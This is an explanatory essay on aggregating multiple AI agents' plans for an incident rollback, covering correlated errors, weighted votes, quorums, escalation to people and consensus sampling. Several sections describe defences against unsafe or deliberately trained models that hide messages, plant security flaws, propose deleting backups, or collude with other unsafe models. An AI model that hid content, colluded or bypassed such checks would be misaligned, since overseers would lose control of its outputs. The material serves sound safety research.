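The check takes almost no time, but it covers only preconditions that somebody has written down. A simulation can reveal others. For example, the owners can run the plan on a copy of the service and see whether the old release starts. When several agents will carry out the plan together, the order of events may vary. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes the rules for coordinating them, and a formal checker then searches for a sequence of events that breaks those rules. The agent uses each sequence the checker finds to repair the rules.

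The owners can also send the combined plan back to the agents that contributed to it. An agent that asked for 97 days of data retention is well placed to notice if the plan omits that requirement. Asking each agent separately which of its conditions the plan violates is better than asking whether it approves, because agents may go along with a plan that others have accepted. Agents that opposed the rollback from the start will probably object again, so the owners should distinguish violated conditions from repeated disagreement.

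Each step can also cite the proposal it came from. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that a combining model may hide an unresolved conflict behind vague wording. The paper's system publishes a combined text only if it can trace the content to its sources. Otherwise, it reports the conflicting positions and the missing evidence. In a repair plan, a step without a source may be a useful addition, but no agent has examined it yet, so the owners should check it first.

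## When agents make the same mistakes

Six agents that propose the same step may all have made the same mistake. Voting, debate and synthesis all treat agreement as evidence that a step is right, but the jury theorem justifies this only if agents err independently. Two agents' errors are independent if learning that one agent is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is. Errors are correlated if agents make them together more often than they would by chance.

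The correlation ρ between two agents' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when each agent is wrong whenever the other is. If each agent errs with probability e, both err with probability e² + ρ × e(1 − e). At e = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this probability is 0.195, compared with 0.09 for independent agents. So when one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time.

### How many votes seven agents are worth

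The share of correct votes varies from task to task, and averaging over more agents reduces this variation. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* gives the variance of that share, for n agents with competence c and average pairwise correlation ρ, as

c(1 − c)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the part in square brackets is 1. The correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of votes:

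n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Average correlation | Effective votes of seven agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit is 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand agents count as only two.

This number doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that for three voters the answer also depends on how often all three are right, which pairwise correlations leave open. In both patterns below, each agent has a competence of 0.7 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5:

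| Agents that are right | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 59.5% | 49% |
| exactly two | 0% | 31.5% |
| exactly one | 31.5% | 0% |
| none | 9% | 19.5% |
| Majority right | 59.5% | 80.5% |

Independent agents would reach 78.4%, so the correlated agents in pattern B do slightly better. When they err, all three err together. Two errors are enough to lose the vote, so the third does no further harm.

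A large group's accuracy depends mainly on how often a shared cause makes most of its agents wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of tasks on which each agent is right less than half the time. For example, agents in one group might be right 80% of the time on four-fifths of tasks but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the logs are misleading. Agents in a second group might be right 88% of the time on half of the tasks and 56% on the other half. Both groups have an average competence of 0.72 and a correlation of about 0.13, so the formula gives the same limit of about eight votes for each. Yet if both groups are very large, the majority is right on about 80% of tasks in the first group and on almost all of them in the second.

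### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers who vote on the outputs of such programs had assumed. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and the researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

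The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

If the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on an input is 1 minus the probability that none fails (the product of their success rates) minus the probability that exactly one fails. This predicts about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

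Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students tested for only one of these. Each shared fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain it.

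Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two researchers who had proposed N-version programming, and three of his former students objected. They called the student programmers' methods casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small to allow much diversity. In their own project at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, they had found few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA project had never tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults can't replace that test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected independence, using methods close to UCLA's and with one of the critics on its team.

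Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had rejected independence for only one program. Their result doesn't mean that voting is useless. By their figures, an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million and an average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have failed on about one. Voting helped a lot, but assuming independence underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

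### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which produced 69 programs. The 48 that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then tested on a million random inputs.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when they had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. They computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared across companies and programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the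 same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

Based on the published counts, about 18 of the 48 programs appear to have shared the circle mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs. These programs would form a majority in 31% of random groups of three and 23% of random groups of seven. A vote among all 48 would get these inputs right, since 18 is a minority. If 25 programs had shared the mistake, the full vote would have been wrong on all of them.

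### Do models from different companies help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as better models shared more of their errors even when different companies had built them.

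Later studies estimated the effective number of votes for panels of models that judge texts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had them decide how two sentences relate logically, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check product data for online shops.

| Panel | Votes | Average correlation | Effective votes |
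|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| the same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| the same six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers, also found that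 mixing families barely reduced shared errors.

A difference in capability had a larger effect. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, which is why the panel of 11 has the most effective votes. But adding weak agents also adds errors, even as it makes them more independent. The panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a harder set of pairs about safety, the panel did better than the three models, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

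Kohli's panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% expected if equally accurate judges made independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli included many items on which those people disagreed. But a vote can also fail to improve on the best model when answers are more clear-cut. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

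Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities. Errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. If the seven traffic figures came from one such model, they would be worth about 1.1 independent estimates. The median can't correct an error that all the agents share.

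### When agreement is evidence

On a yes-or-no question, all wrong agents agree with each other. If there are many possible wrong answers and agents err independently, two of them rarely give the same one. Suppose there are r possible answers, two independent agents each have competence c, and the wrong answers are equally likely. If the agents agree, they are right with probability

c² / (c² + (1 − c)² / (r − 1))

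| Possible answers | Agreement is right, competence 0.7 | Agreement is right, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 31% |
| 3 | 92% | 47% |
| 11 | 98% | 82% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 98% |

McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, found that under these assumptions, adding voters makes a plurality vote more reliable if competence is above 1/r and less reliable if it is below. With two possible answers, this threshold is the jury theorem's one half. For seven agents with a competence of 0.4, the vote is 29% accurate with two possible answers and 47% accurate with three. If wrong answers never match, at least two of the seven agree on the correct answer 84% of the time. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) reports that, for this reason, votes on open-ended tasks are more accurate than the effective number of votes implies.

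A popular wrong answer removes most of this benefit. In one of McAllister and colleagues' simulations there were 11 possible answers, but almost all errors fell on the same one, and plurality voting did no better than with two possible answers. *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes correlated failures in general as shrinking the number of possible answers. Models that chose evenly among 1.7 wrong options, instead of three, would produce the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues measured.

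Even rare shared mistakes make agreement less reliable. Suppose that in 5% of incidents a misleading log entry leads both agents to the same wrong plan, and that otherwise they err independently with a competence of 0.7. With 101 possible plans, they are then right 90% of the time when they agree, instead of 99.8%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 math problems, but were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions. On one of those questions, all four gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the official answer was per gram.

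Agreement on "act" or "wait" is therefore weak evidence. If five of the seven agents separately name the same failed network card out of fifty parts, the owners learn more than they would from five votes to wait. But correct agents may still propose different detailed plans, because several repairs may work. The owners can avoid this by asking for a detailed fact with one right answer, such as which part failed, and deriving the action from it. They should also check whether the agents all took the answer from the same source, such as an outdated manual.

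### Choosing agents that err differently

An early test of diversity used programs that play the board game Go. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues (2014) created many players by randomly changing the settings of one strong program, Fuego. Each team voted on every move against the original Fuego. With five players, diverse teams and teams of identical copies both won about 40% of games. With 25 players, the diverse team won 57% and the team of copies won 45.9%.

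Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, a team of copies keeps choosing badly in some fixed share of positions however large it gets, while a diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows. The result for diverse teams requires each agent to have separate misjudgments. The actual players were variants of one program, and the researchers suggest that all of them may have played badly in some positions.

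Small changes to a language model seem to add little diversity. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of one model different strategies for competition math, such as working backwards, but this didn't help. In Hossain and colleagues' panel, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles. Training a second copy of a judge from a different random start added only 0.11 effective votes.

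If the owners can't avoid using related agents, they can at least stop those agents from dominating the vote. If four of the seven agents run the same model and the other three run different ones, the four outvote the other three whenever they make the same mistake. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting within each model family first, then among the families. This method requires knowing only which agents are related. It improves results if families differ in size, errors correlate more within families than between them, and each family is right more often than not.

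In most of these tests, all the agents also worked from the same question or specification. Giving them different evidence, such as logs for some and a test server for others, might reduce shared errors more than changing the model. But an agent that sees less evidence may also be wrong more often.

### Weighting votes by track record

If some agents are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best rule for K options gives an agent with competence c the weight

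w = ln((K − 1) × c / (1 − c))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The option with the highest total weight wins. With two options, the weight is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add up.

| Competence | Weight with two options | Weight with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
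| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

With two options, one agent with an accuracy of 0.9 outvotes two with an accuracy of 0.7, but with four options the two win by 3.89 to 3.30, because they would seldom pick the same wrong option by chance. If an agent is right 40% of the time, its vote counts against its answer when there are two options and in favor of it when there are four.

Setting the weights requires an estimate of each agent's accuracy on similar tasks with known answers. After 50 past incidents, an estimate of 0.7 still has a margin of error of about ±0.13. The proof also assumes that agents err independently, whatever the correct answer is. Three copies that always agree and are right 70% of the time would get a total weight of 2.54 and outvote an agent that is right 90% of the time, although together they are no more accurate than one copy. Kohli tested weighting by accuracy and an established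 method that estimates each judge's typical errors. Even with access to the correct answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### Learning from how answers go together

Ai and colleagues call the weighted vote Optimal Weight. They also developed versions that don't require knowing the correct answers, only every agent's answers to many questions with the same number of options. If agents' errors are independent, their accuracy can be inferred from how often they agree. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and the pairs agree 66%, 58% and 54% of the time. If all three do better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% fit these rates.

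Their other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses how often each agent gives an answer when another agent gives a particular one. It starts with an answer's vote count and subtracts the votes these patterns would predict if the other agents had answered differently. In their example, two agents are always right and two guess between two options, so only the reliable agents' answers help predict each other. When both guessers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied at 2 to 2. The patterns predict 1.67 votes for the correct answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so the correct answer wins after the subtraction.

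The table shows results for four models, mostly from 2024, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The results columns cover, in order, choices between two responses, general knowledge, and predictions of which women would drop out of a health program.

| Method | Preferences | Knowledge | Health program |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
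| Optimal Weight, estimated without answers | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

On knowledge questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, estimated weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%. The new methods also beat majority voting on a panel of eight models, some of them related.

With both methods, a shared error can still look like skill. If the two guessers were copies that always made the same guess, they would predict each other as well as the two reliable agents do, and the owners couldn't tell from the data which pair to trust. The methods also need a fixed list of options, so the owners could use them for the two premises or the rollback but not for free-form plans. A company with twenty recorded incidents has too little data to estimate how seven agents' answers are correlated, though it could get more by running the agents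 on simulated faults.

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) offer a version that uses repeated runs of a single model. Without using any known answers, they split 128 runs into 16 groups and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed with each other. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking for shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing a voting method. When they applied their own selection procedure to eight fact-checking datasets, it chose plain majority voting every time. Even if the owners keep plain majority voting, they can use such a set to find which of the seven agents tend to be wrong on the same incidents.

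## When the system should decline to act

If two agents disagree about whether the old release can read the current records, one of them is wrong, but their votes can't show which. A system that must always return a plan has to guess. It can avoid guessing if it is allowed to return "no plan." The system's owners then have to decide how much agreement to require before it returns a plan, and what happens when the agents don't reach that level.

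### Setting a quorum

Suppose seven agents independently judge whether to roll back, each with a 0.7 probability of being right, and the system acts only if a quorum supports the rollback.

| Votes required | Rolls back when it shouldn't | Fails to roll back when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 (two thirds) | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 67.1% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 91.8% |

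The best quorum depends on how much harm each mistake does. If k agents vote for the rollback and 7 − k against, the votes are (0.7/0.3)²ᵏ⁻⁷ times as probable if the rollback is right as if it is wrong. With even prior odds, the owners should act when this number is larger than the harm from a wrong rollback divided by the harm from a missed one. Four votes are enough if a wrong rollback does up to 2.3 times as much harm as a missed one, five if it does up to 12.7 times as much, six up to 69 and seven up to 377. Beyond that, even a unanimous vote is not enough. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, likewise derive the best quorum from the prior bias toward the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group.

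Requiring unanimity therefore suits irreversible steps such as deleting data. But the 0.02% figure assumes that the agents make errors independently. If all seven make the same mistake, neither a unanimity rule nor a majority vote will stop it.

In the table, every vote below the quorum counts as a decision not to act. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) adds a third outcome, escalation. Its rule rejects a change if enough evaluators oppose it or if one with a veto does, approves it if enough support it, and otherwise escalates the decision. Riskier changes need larger quorums, more varied evaluators or human review. If the owners require five of seven votes either to approve or to reject, and no agent has a veto, the agents decide correctly 64.7% of the time, decide wrongly 2.9% of the time and escalate the rest. The escalated cases are the 4 to 3 votes, in which the majority is right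 only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

A larger quorum can also improve accuracy when agents vote on one leader's proposal, because a poor proposal wins as soon as it has enough votes. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), such groups answered 64 of 100 questions correctly with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a majority quorum. A system in which evaluators scored every agent's answer got 71 right.

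### Waiting has a cost

The service keeps failing while the agents wait. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a group that considers random proposals one at a time until enough members approve one. The best threshold is between unanimity, which causes excessive delay, and a weak majority, which lets poor proposals through. It depends on how likely a member is to gain more than average from a proposal.

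The owners also need to choose what the system does by default when no plan reaches the quorum. They can leave the new release running if the fault only slows pages, but if it is corrupting customer records, it is safer to stop accepting new data until somebody decides. Any group of agents large enough to block the quorum can force the default, so the owners shouldn't choose one that a faulty or self-interested agent would favor.

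The default also matters when the system asks a person. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can send a human a question with fixed options and a default that applies if no answer arrives in time. An agent can also abstain and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. Frequent abstentions may be a sign of missing tools or unclear policies.

### Consensus sampling

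A quorum requires plans that the system can group and count. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the probability that each model gives to an output instead. They are concerned with harms that nobody can find by reading the output, such as a hidden message or a planted security flaw. Their method takes k models, a number s of models that the owners assume to be safe, and a limit of R rounds:

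1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate. This is the same as drawing from the average of the models.
2. Ask every model how probable it was to write exactly this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k answers.
4. If the candidate fails, start again. After R failures, return no plan.

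Take three models, with s = 2, that choose among three plans:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roll back | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| patch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3/4 |
| delete the backups | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The method draws the deletion plan 30% of the time but never accepts it. In each round, it returns the rollback with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 and the patch with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3. A round therefore fails half of the time, and the method abstains after R rounds with probability 0.5ᴿ.

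A model's risk is the probability that it writes something unsafe. Kalai and colleagues proved that over R rounds, the method's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of returning a given plan is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, which equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. That average can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models assign to the plan. Adding this up over all unsafe plans and R rounds gives the bound. For example, with three models and s = 2, if two models each have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the method runs for ten rounds, its risk is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the third model's risk.

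At least s of the models must be safe for the request in question, and the system must be able to read the models' probabilities. Nobody has to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe. The limit on risk applies to each request separately, so the risk adds up over many requests.

The safe models must also overlap, or the method will abstain often. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all plans, of the lower of their two probabilities. For models 1 and 2 it is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is only 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or 35% for ten rounds. More rounds reduce abstention but raise the upper limit on risk, and Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on both at once.

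In another test, on 30 image requests, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four. Thirty requests are too few to rule out occasional failures.

The method is more likely to abstain on long plans. Suppose a plan has 300 tokens and a second model gives each token 90% of the probability that the first model gave it. The second model's probability for the whole text is then 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, times the first's. If the third model differs just as much, the method will almost certainly abstain, even if all three models would roll back. Kalai and colleagues note that differences may accumulate more slowly, because a good model continues in whatever style the text has already adopted. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified outputs.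 The owners could therefore apply the method only to the choice among "roll back", "patch" and "wait", but the guarantee would not cover the commands that carry out the choice.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on complete responses. They had trained two models to end every answer with a joke, but each model had also learned to start with its own unwanted word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, which avoided the unwanted words but also lost the jokes.

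### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that, after R failures, keeps up to s of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the k − s models that give it the highest probabilities, then returns the candidate with the largest total. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and that the models have some overlap.

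If the system must choose a plan even after all R rounds fail, its limit on risk has an extra term equal to the probability that all R rounds fail times the probability that the forced choice is unsafe. This term becomes tiny with reasonable overlap and many rounds. But when plans are long and there is almost no overlap, nearly every request ends in a forced choice, and the limit guarantees very little.

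In the three-model example with R = 2, the variant returns the deletion plan in 21% of all cases, while the original method never does. Both rounds fail 25% of the time, and the variant then chooses whichever of the two rejected plans has the highest probability under any single model. If the deletion plan is among them, the variant chooses it because its highest probability is 0.9. More rounds make this dangerous outcome less common.

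The paper's simulations count an output as safe if it comes from a safe model. By subtraction from the published rates, the outcomes were:

| | Safe output | Unsafe output | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models cooperate | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Variant, unsafe models cooperate | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

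The variant returns many more safe outputs, and a larger share of its outputs is safe. But it also returns about twice as many unsafe outputs per request. That may be acceptable for a chatbot whose users can ignore a bad answer. For a system that executes plans on a live service, the original method is better unless waiting is nearly as harmful as a bad plan.

### What agreement predicts

Escalating disagreements makes sense only if agents are right more often when they agree. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models from different companies answered the same questions. The last two columns show how often the panel was right when it answered only the questions on which enough models agreed, with the share of questions it answered in parentheses.

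| Questions | Always answer | At least three agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| competition math (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 98.5% (94%) | 99.5% (85%) |
| olympiad problems | 73.4% | 88.8% (72%) | 92.5% (53%) |
| graduate science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 69.4% (31%) | 76.9% (13%) |
| broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 55.9% (78%) | 70.2% (48%) |

Agreement among the models was informative in every domain, but much less so in science than in math. It also predicted whether programs worked. When all four models' programs behaved identically, 95.2% passed the final tests, compared with 52.9% when they differed.

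Repeated runs of a single small model can agree unanimously and still often be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question. On a standard exam, 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on expert-level questions 79% were. The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, and correct ones 3% to 6%. When they combined this test with a check of whether the eight explanations supported each other, the system declined 45% of the unanimous exam questions, and its error rate on the rest was 9.0%, down from 13.4%.

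The owners can set their own threshold from past incidents, as Wang and colleagues do from past questions, but strong guarantees require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that agreed plans fail at most 5% of the time, the owners would need 59 past incidents in which the agents agreed on a plan, with no failures. With only 20 such incidents, they could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most about 14%.

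### More samples, a test or a person

Drawing more samples takes fewer resources than any other response to a split vote. *LLMs as a Jury* also tested a panel that starts with two models and calls two more only if the first two disagree. This panel was as accurate as always calling four models, and it averaged 2.2 calls on competition math and 3.4 on graduate science.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) starts with five runs and adds more, up to 13, while the largest group of matching answers is below 60%. If the vote is still split after 13 runs, the system picks the largest group, although abstaining would be safer. The paper reports that errors fell from 1,100 per million with five runs to 3.4 per million. Its argument assumes independent errors, but its data cast doubt on this. If each run erred independently 5% of the time, two or more of five would be wrong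 on about 2% of actions. Yet 11% of actions triggered extra runs, so either errors clustered on hard actions or the system failed to match equivalent answers.

A second call to judge the candidates is best used only when the votes are split. On tasks where the votes mostly agreed, it lowered the success of Lee and colleagues' web agents by 4.4 points.

If the agents disagree about a fact, an easy, reversible test is usually better than more votes. Based on the seven agents' votes, there was a 14% chance that at least one premise of the rollback was false. A test that always settles the matter is then worth the delay if a wrong rollback would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. Restoring a copy of the database on a spare server could be such a test for the risk of data loss.

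If the agents disagree about goals, or if no safe test exists, a person should decide. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), which deals with content moderation, counts five agents as agreeing if at least four give the same verdict, and also compares their reasons. The preliminary results in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* suggest that different reasons alone are a poor trigger for involving a person. This trigger caught most of the cases that divided human reviewers, but also flagged many that didn't. The reviewers disagreed least when the agents gave the same verdict for different reasons.

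### Carrying out only the shared steps

The system doesn't have to choose between a complete plan and nothing. If every proposal starts with a backup, it can make the backup now and postpone the choice between a rollback and a patch. This is safe under three conditions:

- The step can run without any of the disputed steps.
- Every proposal still works afterwards.
- The step does no harm if nothing follows it.

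A step can appear in every proposal and still fail these conditions. If one agent wants to export the records before deleting the local copy and another wants to take a snapshot first, the only shared step is the deletion, which destroys the data if carried out alone. Every plan may also include stopping the database, but doing that first breaks any plan that needs to export records beforehand. Taking the service offline may be part of every plan, yet it is a bad first step if the agents then need three hours to agree on the second.

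All seven agents propose diverting at least 10% of traffic, and six propose at least 20%. The owners can divert 10% immediately if they can increase the share later and a small diversion does no harm.

Agents may share a step out of habit, even if the task doesn't require it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) lists the tools used in more than half of the successful runs on a task, but notes that these tools may be neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Steps shared by untested proposals are even weaker evidence of what the task requires.

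Narang and colleagues keep the shared part of a text in a similar way. For each possible next token, their method takes the lowest probability that any model assigns it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. In the joke experiment, this kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and removed every unwanted opening word. But requiring all the models to agree also removes useful behavior that one of them lacks. When only three of four models had learned the joke, it disappeared from all 128 responses, while a quorum of three kept it in 104. The same quorum also let in more bad medical advice as more models learned it. When one, two and three of the four models were trained on such advice, 1, 13 and 36 of 80 responses were bad, respectively.
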